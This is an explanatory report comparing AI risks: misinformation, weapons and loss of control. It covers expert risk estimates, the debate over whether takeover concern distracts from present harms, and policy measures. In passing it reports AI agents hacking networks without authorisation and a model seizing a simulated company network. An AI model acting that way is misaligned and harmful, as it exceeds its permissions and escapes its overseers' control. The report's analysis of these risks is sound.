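Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with two colleagues. They describe language models as systems that stitch together likely sequences of words without regard to what the words mean. Readers supply the meaning themselves, so they easily trust fluent text that is false or prejudiced.

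In March 2023 the four replied to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that the real harms of AI come from the decisions of people and companies, and named three: exploiting workers and taking data without consent, synthetic media that damages the information people rely on, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted developers to disclose the data they used and people to know when they were looking at synthetic media.

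Unlike the other positions, this one doesn't require anyone to accept a forecast first. The harms have victims who can describe what happened to them, and identifiable culprits whom a court or regulator can hold responsible. The position also treats misinformation as part of a wider problem of who controls the technology, so evidence that fake election ads persuade few people would weaken only part of its case. Its weakness is that it sets future priorities from present evidence. Whether a model understands what it writes has little bearing on whether it can break into a computer network, and AI agents have now done that without authorisation. Gebru, Bender and their colleagues also make the distraction argument, which needs separate evidence.

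### No special priority for catastrophe

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss in *AI as Normal Technology*. They think that if AI does spread slowly, inequality, lost trust, a weaker press and mass surveillance matter much more than catastrophes. Their priorities are close to those of Gebru and Bender.

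In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on forecasts of human extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes. Nobody has a comparable record of AI takeovers, or a tested theory from which to derive the chance of one, so the estimates are personal feelings expressed as numbers. A forecaster who is accurate about elections can still be badly wrong about something that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour measures that would be useful whether or not the catastrophe is likely, such as better defences for computer systems and public health.

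Those who decline to use the numbers are right that they are weak, but governments still have to choose which risks to spend money on. A government that spends nothing on takeover risk is acting as though the chance were too small to matter, and it has no better evidence for that than Hinton has for his estimate of 10 to 20%.

### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest attempt so far to compare many AI risks on one scale. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

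Experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which governments and companies take "pragmatic", cost-effective measures. The table gives the average probability they assigned to a catastrophic outcome.

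| Category | Experts rating it | Business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Deliberate disinformation and surveillance | 96 | Between 5% and about 20% | 5–10% |

Saeri and colleagues report that the misalignment figure fell 8 points to 9%, which implies a starting figure of about 17%, before allowing for rounding. Their text gives no exact number for deliberate disinformation, but it does imply a range. Every risk stayed above 5% with pragmatic measures, disinformation was not among the five that stayed above 10%, and the largest falls were about 10 points. That range is too wide to show whether the experts thought deliberate disinformation more or less dangerous than accidental falsehood.

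MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, defines "false information" as content that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently. Deliberate lies fall into a second category, with surveillance and censorship, and the loss of a shared reality is a third. The 12.8% therefore covers only part of misinformation in the broad sense, and perhaps not the most dangerous part.

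AI takeover has no category of its own. "Misalignment" includes harm far short of AI taking lasting control, while "dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" ranges from a state's autonomous weapons to a lone criminal using an ordinary chatbot.

### What counts as catastrophic

In this study by the research group MIT FutureTech, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a whole civilisation, such as global democratic collapse or a total surveillance state. When several kinds of harm were possible, experts had to use the highest level that applied, so a cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe.

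The 21% is the chance that AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause any of these outcomes, so the chance of a million deaths must be lower, perhaps much lower. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". It gives the full definition further down, but someone who read only the first sentence would mistake the combined figure for the chance of millions of deaths.

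The financial threshold is also easier to reach than the human one. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it when the pilot showed that some risks already cause more damage than that each year. They acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, since lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The estimates for each category also can't be combined into one overall risk. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against this calculation because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For example, one engineered pandemic could appear under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

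### How far the ranking holds

The gap between weapons and false information is 8.2 percentage points, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap (15.1 to 27.5% for weapons and 8.9 to 18.1% for false information). Treating the two groups of experts as independent gives a rough range of about half a point to 16 points for the true gap. Weapons probably rank higher than false information on this measure, but the four-point gap between weapons and misalignment is too small to mean much.

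Other measures from the same study make the order look less firm. On a severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), weapons averaged 3.49 and false information 3.44. The averages are close because experts expected a lot of moderate harm from false information, but they understate the difference in damage because each step up the scale means roughly a hundredfold increase in financial loss. When Saeri and colleagues let all participants pick three top concerns from all the risks, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 22.1% deliberate disinformation and 21.6% the loss of a shared reality.

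The panel may also be more worried than most specialists. Some participants nominated themselves, and 20% of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. People rated only their own fields, so comparing two risks also means comparing two groups, each of which may have chosen its field because the risk worried them. The last round ended in November 2025, before agents attacked Hugging Face and a model took over AISI's simulated company network. Nobody knows how much these events would have changed the estimates.

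Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk management systems would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable. Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, compares AI with nuclear power and aviation, where regulators would not accept such odds. Aviation estimates can be checked against accident records, however, while the study measures what experts believe. If the real chances were a tenth as large, the risks might rank the same while the case for emergency measures became much weaker.

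### Estimates of extinction

A five-year horizon suits weapons and misinformation better than takeover, which most people who fear it expect later. For the longer run, the best-known source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Specialists and superforecasters estimated various risks to humanity, then tried to persuade one another. In the institute's definitions, a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. These are the median answers:

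| Event | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |

Specialists and superforecasters both put AI above engineered pathogens, which gives some support to those who rank takeover first. But the categories may overlap, since someone might use AI to design a pathogen. Extinction caused by AI is also not the same as takeover. The disagreement between the groups is larger than the difference between the risks. Specialists thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about 8 times as likely as superforecasters did, and for 2030 the ratio was 200.

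The tournament's estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. These are far below the Delphi figures, largely because the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe is a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, while the Delphi threshold starts at one million.

Superforecasters have a better record on ordinary questions, but they gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The AI specialists gave 8.6%. The institute later found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk, so we can't use their track records to decide which group to believe about extinction.

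Discussion has not closed the gap either. In a later study, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

Surveys of AI researchers give higher figures than the tournament, but the answers vary with the wording of the question. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some were asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked only about such an outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. This suggests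 that many respondents had no settled estimate and that the words "inability to control" made the danger easier to picture.

### Two disasters with the same expected toll

The usual way to compare a likely disaster with a far worse but unlikely one is to multiply the chance of each by its death toll. For example, a 20% chance of an attack that kills one million people and a 0.0025% chance (1 in 40,000) of a takeover that kills all eight billion would each give an expected toll of 200,000 deaths.

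- 20% × 1,000,000 = 200,000 expected deaths
- 0.0025% × 8,000,000,000 = 200,000 expected deaths

By this measure, the two deserve equal concern. Takeover comes first if the chance of extinction is any higher, and the attack does if it is any lower. The tournament's estimates for 2030 fall on both sides of this threshold. The specialists' 0.02% would mean 1.6 million expected deaths, eight times the toll of the attack, while the superforecasters' 0.0001% would mean 8,000, or 4% of that toll.

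The 20% is invented, and the Delphi study's 21% cannot replace it because it includes financial and political catastrophes. If only one in ten of the weapons catastrophes the experts had in mind killed a million people, the chance would be 2.1% and the expected toll 21,000 deaths. An extinction risk of 0.00026% would match that. But a million deaths is only the bottom of the range, and a severe pandemic could kill many times more. Small changes to either estimate can therefore change which risk ranks higher.

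Misinformation hardly appears in a calculation that counts deaths, because it seldom kills people directly. To include it, someone would have to decide how many deaths are as bad as the loss of a free election. Saeri and colleagues raise this problem and do not claim to have solved it. People who put present harms first can fairly say that counting deaths builds a ranking into the method before anyone looks at the evidence.

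### When the probability is tiny

Many people are unwilling to let a very small chance of an enormous loss determine their decisions. Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem with a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead offers his victim an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet today. The mugger can keep raising the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, even if the victim barely believes him.

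One response, defended by the philosopher Bradley Monton, is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the 0.0025% chance of takeover counts as zero, and weapons come first by a wide margin. But the result depends on the length of the period considered. If the same risk recurred in each of the next 20 five-year periods, it would add up to about 0.05% over a century and pass the threshold. A government that planned five years at a time would therefore ignore a danger it would take seriously if it planned for the century.

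Uncertainty about an estimate is also a poor reason to treat it as zero. Someone who is 90% sure that takeover is impossible, but gives a 10% chance that the specialists' 0.02% is right, should use 0.002%. That is only slightly below the level at which the two disasters rank equally.

The Pascal's mugging objection does not apply to the people who put takeover first, because they do not think the chance is small. Hinton puts it at 10 to 20%, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster if superintelligence is built with anything like current methods. Sceptics would have to show that these estimates are too high.

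### How much effort can achieve

Extra money is badly spent on a large risk that nobody can reduce. In the example, both disasters have the same expected toll, so the money would save more expected lives if spent on whichever risk it would reduce by the larger proportion. A programme that cut the chance of the attack by a twentieth, from 20% to 19%, would save 10,000 expected lives. Work on takeover would have to cut its chance by the same proportion, from 0.0025% to about 0.0024%, to save as many. If it cut that chance by only a hundredth of its current level, it would save 2,000.

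This reasoning can put present harms first even when they are smaller. Suppose an existing harm is certain to kill 30,000 people over the same period, and a well-understood measure would halve that number. The measure would save 15,000 lives, more than the programme against the attack, and the result would be far easier to verify.

In the Delphi study, experts estimated that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe by about 43% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 47% for misalignment, which is not a meaningful difference. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so each expert may have imagined different policies. The researchers also did not ask what any measure would cost or whether it would work. The figures show that experts expect effort to help against both risks, but not where it would help more.

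The camps disagree as much about what will work as about the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think technical safety research has little chance of succeeding in time, so they call for a halt. Amodei thinks companies and governments can probably manage the risks through limited rules that they tighten as evidence accumulates. Both camps take takeover very seriously but would spend the same budget quite differently.

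### Future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the second would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

If those lives count and another 100 billion people would otherwise be born, extinction would mean the loss of 108 billion lives. A chance of about 0.0002% would then match the 20% chance of a million deaths in expected lives lost. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 is about half that, but it would also match if 200 billion lives were at stake. Someone who expects a long human future can therefore put takeover first while accepting the most sceptical numbers in the tournament.

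Many philosophers reject this step. On one common view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who are never born lose nothing, so the calculation should count only the eight billion people in the original example. The argument also multiplies a very uncertain probability by a very uncertain number of future people, so those who distrust small probabilities will distrust it even more.

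Concern for the future does not automatically put takeover ahead of weapons either, since an engineered pathogen could also end humanity. Taken at face value, the tournament's medians imply that superforecasters expected about one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with one in 80 for engineered pathogens. By the specialists' medians, an engineered pandemic is less likely than an AI catastrophe but somewhat more likely to end in extinction if it happens (one in three, compared with one in four). Another reason to put takeover first is that it could permanently deprive people of control over their future without killing them, which a count of deaths would miss.

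Giving weight to future generations makes misinformation a more important risk only if the damage lasts. A fair election can follow one distorted by lies, but a propaganda system that kept one regime in power for centuries would harm many generations. Misinformation would also matter more if it made an AI takeover more likely, but nobody has estimated the size of either effect.

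## Does concern about takeover draw attention from present harms?

Concern about AI takeover probably does not draw the public's attention away from present harms. In the best experiments so far, people who read warnings about an AI catastrophe were about as worried about misinformation, bias and job losses as people who had not read them. It is harder to tell whether such warnings affect laws, budgets and lobbying, because the evidence on those is indirect.

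### The complaint and its opposite

The distraction argument became prominent in 2023. That June, *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In a critical reply, *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) writes that the editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. They thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

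Gebru, Bender and their two co-authors had made a similar case in March, when Gebru's institute published their reply to the open letter calling for a pause (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" because, they argued, talk of powerful digital minds makes machines seem responsible for what companies do. They wanted the people already affected, such as artists and gig workers, to have a say.

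The argument combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. One is that people who hear about extinction care less about harms already happening. Another is that governments spend money and legislative time on takeover that would otherwise go to those harms. The last is that companies talk about distant dangers to avoid rules on the products they sell now.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms. For each supposed effect of such talk, they ask whether the effect exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from current harms. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They conclude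 that the argument is largely unsupported. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but that does not make the three questions less useful.

People most concerned about takeover make the opposite complaint. Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that attention to modern problems too small to kill everyone derailed the effort to prevent the one that could. Others say that American politicians came to associate the word "safety" with campaigns against bias and misinformation, and so stopped listening to warnings about losing control of AI. Both complaints imply that one cause can gain attention only at another's expense.

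### What headlines do to people's concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether such narratives distract the public. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

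One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a comparison group read no headlines. The headlines came from real articles, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content more than in tone.

Everyone then rated possible outcomes of AI. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up probability and severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions. The table shows how much reading the existential headlines changed people's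 ratings, compared with reading no headlines.

| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

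The asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The team had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance alone.

The headlines made AI seem more capable of catastrophe, as their content would suggest. If they had also distracted people from present harms, the ratings of immediate harm would have fallen. Only the rating of impact in May fell, and that change narrowly missed significance after the correction. The June experiment did not reproduce the fall, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and each person rated every statement. Its margin of error was about 0.3 points either way, and its results make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. But half the May participants were British and none of the June participants were,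 so British readers might still react differently.

In every group in the June experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

### Ratings and choices

These results are good evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make people care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. By 2024 participants had already lived through a year of warnings from famous scientists, so the experiments measured the effect of a few more headlines.

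A rating scale also lets people avoid choosing between risks. Someone can rate misinformation and takeover nine out of ten each, but a minister with room for only one bill has to prioritize. Hoes interprets the findings with suitable caution, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

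A later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did make people choose. It tested 18 campaign messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, people picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups.

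If warnings about extinction were crowding out other worries, they would presumably have done better in this direct comparison. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations and want governments to reduce the risk of extinction, so they would not have hoped for this result. But the test measured which messages people found compelling, not whether anyone then signed a petition or called a politician. Misinformation was also not among the six themes tested.

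The same team had surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Voters' fear of superintelligence is therefore unlikely to be why a government would neglect misinformation.

### Newspapers and legislatures

Along with public opinion, editors and politicians set priorities by deciding what to print and what to debate. Researchers can count the topics that newspapers and parliaments cover, but cannot observe what the same institutions would have covered without warnings about takeover.

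Counts of news stories do not show takeover dominating the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risks featured in 6.7% of North American coverage of AI risks, compared with 50.9% for the broad category of societal risks. The existential share in Europe was 9.0%, so even if every one of those stories had replaced one about a present harm, less than a tenth of European coverage would have been displaced. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists gave misinformation and misuse more prominence, relative to other risks, than academic researchers did. Neither result shows which stories led the front page, which may matter more than their number.

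*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) covers 74 opinion pieces about AI that leading Swedish newspapers had published by October 2023. Of these, 31 centred on short-term risks, 11 on long-term risks and 32 on no risk. Short-term and long-term pieces both became more common after ChatGPT appeared, but short-term pieces increased much more. Academics wrote most of the long-term pieces, and politicians wrote none. One of the researchers had co-written a piece whose title means "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems", so a colleague classified that one.

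Misinformation is already firmly on the agenda of US state governments. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by state AI committees with research papers on people's use of technology. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers, while cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in only 13% of the reports but 57% of the papers. These figures fit the complaint that present harms draw attention from takeover better than the opposite complaint, though they concern weapons more than takeover. States may also reasonably leave weapons to the federal government.

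National legislatures discuss takeover. In Britain, the House of Lords Library has prepared a briefing on loss of control and the government's efforts to reduce the risk. When MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, some raised the threat to humanity's existence, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025). Another speaker thought AI's role in defence was perhaps the most pressing issue, and also wanted AI to speed up work in hospitals and courts. MPs could raise all of these subjects in one debate, but drafting legislation on them would take more time.

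The distraction argument is most plausible for small, closed agendas. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that one US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people gave 15 hours of testimony. With so few places, an executive invited to discuss superintelligence can displace someone who has lost a job or a benefit because of an algorithm. The 2023 Bletchley summit is another example, since its organisers deliberately left misinformation to other processes. Swoboda and colleagues reply that global meetings naturally concentrate on global risks, as climate summits deal with warming and not with local air pollution. That is a fair defence of one summit, but only if the other processes have the money and staff to handle the issues left to them.

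### Money

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to those worried about takeover, made the first serious attempt to check with data whether that worry draws attention from present harms. He looked at policy, Google searches, the online followings of prominent critics, and grants. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Grunewald found that interest in most present harms, and in the people who campaign on them, had held steady or grown since that spring's warnings about AI.

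Grants were the most concrete measure of attention to present harms. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's 2021 grant to the League had been $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. Gebru's institute received $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

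Grunewald called each piece of his evidence weak, and it is now three years old. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so the August awards may have been decided before the warnings. In a statistical model he built from the search data, interest in existential risk was associated with slightly lower interest in copyright, but for most topics there was no clear effect. Above all, the grants are private, so they do not show how a government divides a fixed budget for testing AI, where the two causes compete most directly.

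Arvind Narayanan once held the view that concern about takeover distracts from present harms. In 2023 he and Sayash Kapoor published *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared two years later, Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had thought so for more than a year. He did not think distraction had happened in either people's opinions or the campaigns that influence policy. He also thought the coalitions concerned with takeover and with present harms had often benefited from each other since the executive order, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

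### Companies with something to sell

The claim about companies is the hardest to test because it concerns motives. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a specific version of it. The paper argues that AI companies and safety organisations invoke an arms race and speculative existential risks to justify looser standards. As a result, it says, ill-defined tests replace the established methods of safety engineering, and armed forces adopt AI systems that would have failed under those methods. This makes the distraction argument a matter of national security, on which critics of the industry and defence officials might agree. Proving it would require evidence that officials accepted a lower standard because of talk about existential risk, and not because they wanted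 the systems quickly.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies benefit from frightening people. Tobacco and energy companies historically played down the dangers of their products. In 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. The alleged restrictions look like an attempt to limit discussion of every kind of harm. Scaring politicians is also a risky way to avoid regulation, because it tends to make them pass more.

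Some companies have also used the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI developer Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday scenarios at the Bletchley summit. A company has an obvious reason to talk about bias if it expects strict rules on its largest models, and to talk about superintelligence if it fears lawsuits over its current products.

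Companies' lobbying is better evidence than their stated fears. A rule that applies only once a model reaches some future capability places little burden on companies today, so a company that supports such a rule while opposing duties on current products would fit the critics' account. Swoboda and colleagues accept that such laws could distract from present harms, but found that politicians were not taking that approach. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One state in one year is a small sample, and a veto does not show who lobbied for what.

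### Can the two camps share an agenda?

Several writers have tried to end the dispute by arguing that present harms and takeover risk need the same work. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an influential case for this in 2019, before the public quarrel began. They observed that early decisions can set the path a technology follows, so governments' choices about current systems may limit what they can do about later ones. For example, a regulator that never gains the power to inspect today's chatbots will probably not have it when the systems are far more dangerous. Price adds that limited money is a reason to plan for both risks together, because separate specialists might duplicate each other's work.

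Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 *Time* article, that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction threats. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and treats existing AI as a contributor to existential risk, since it could worsen dangers from other sources. On this view, researchers who study propaganda are already working on existential risk, though nobody has estimated how much their work reduces it.

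A shared agenda can help when one measure reduces both present harms and takeover risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government has £10 million to spend. Each million prevents 3 units of present harm if spent on a measure that targets only those harms, or removes 3 units of takeover risk if spent on a measure that targets only takeover. A shared measure, such as giving independent inspectors access to models, achieves 2 units of each per million. Splitting the budget evenly between the two targeted measures would achieve 15 units of each, while spending it all on the shared measure would achieve 20.

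| How the government spends £10 million | Present harms | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| All on present harms | 30 | 0 |
| All on takeover | 0 | 30 |
| Half on each | 15 | 15 |
| All on the shared measure | 20 | 20 |

Both camps do better with the shared measure than with an even split, even though it is a third less effective for each purpose than the specialised measures. This holds as long as the shared measure is more than half as effective as the specialised ones. But each camp would do better by winning the whole budget, so a camp that expects to win has little reason to compromise. The proposals are therefore most useful when neither camp can win the whole budget, which may be why the coalitions have benefited from each other without wanting to cooperate.

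Some measures address only present harms or only takeover. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction argument, concede that removing biased and abusive material from training data might help with present harms and do nothing about takeover. Halting the development of superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares want, would leave today's deepfake software running. Such measures need separate funding, and the proposals do not rank them.

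Trippenbach and colleagues suggest a different kind of alliance. They would campaign on jobs and children, which people already care about, to create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. Success would depend on what the resulting law contained, since a law that protects children from manipulative chatbots could pass easily without addressing loss of control. Parents who joined to protect children might also feel misled if they learned that the organisers had mainly wanted to prevent loss of control.

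Grunewald thought the debate over distraction drew attention away from the question of how large each risk is. Two people who agreed on the size of the risks would soon agree on how to divide the money. Given current estimates, though, they are unlikely to agree, and governments still have to pass budgets.

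## Which of these risks have governments and companies acted on?

Governments and AI companies have acted on weapons proliferation and loss of control, often addressing both in the same document. They have done much less about misinformation. Among the main rules for frontier developers, only the EU's code of practice covers all three risks, and its misinformation provisions cover only deliberate manipulation. The United States has left misinformation to state election laws, and federal judges have blocked some of them.

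The table shows ten measures as they stood in December 2026. A dash means that the measure does nothing specific about that risk.

| Measure | Weapons | Misinformation | Loss of control | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | CBRN weapons and cyberattack | Harmful manipulation | Covered | Voluntary, but tied to binding duties |
| California's SB 53 | CBRN weapons and cyberattack | – | Covered | In force since January 2026 |
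| New York's RAISE Act | CBRN weapons and cyberattack | – | Covered | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Disclosure of safety tests | – | Disclosure of safety tests | Passed in 2026 |
| US AI Action Plan | Biosecurity and model testing | Removes the term from federal guidance | Research on controlling AI | Recommendations to federal agencies |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models | Some research on persuasion | Tests models | Active, with no power to block a release |
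| White House accord | Cyber, biological and chemical threats | – | Hacking by the models themselves | Voluntary |
| US policy on synthetic DNA | Screening of orders | – | – | Issued in November 2026, full force in October 2027 |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Disease detection and vaccines | – | – | Announced in October 2026 |
| US state laws on election deepfakes | – | Bans or labels before a vote | – | Judges have ruled against laws in California and Montana |

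### Laws for frontier developers

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter must assess the risks of CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

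The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot used for propaganda could meet this definition, but one that mistakenly names a dead man as the current pope would not, because nobody is using it to distort beliefs or behaviour. The EU deals with most other misinformation through separate laws. The AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate.

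California's SB 53 is the main American law of this kind. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and requires them to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition covers weapons and loss of control, but it would not cover a propaganda campaign.

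New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, puts similar duties on the same companies and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Anthropic supported all three. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes them as transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. He thinks a stricter law would have been premature in 2023 or 2024, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and legislators could easily have missed the real ones.

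Even the RAISE Act's disclosure requirements met well-funded opposition. The Standard reports that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent $8 million against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, in a congressional primary.

### Washington's voluntary approach

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so federal policy consists mostly of plans, orders and agreements. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended screening DNA orders, testing frontier models for weapons and cyber risks, and funding research on how to control AI systems. It also called on the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk. The guidance was voluntary, so the deletion removed no legal duty, but it showed that the administration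 did not regard misinformation as a risk for AI policy to manage.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Officials kept the resulting framework private that August, Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), so outsiders cannot check which risks it covers.

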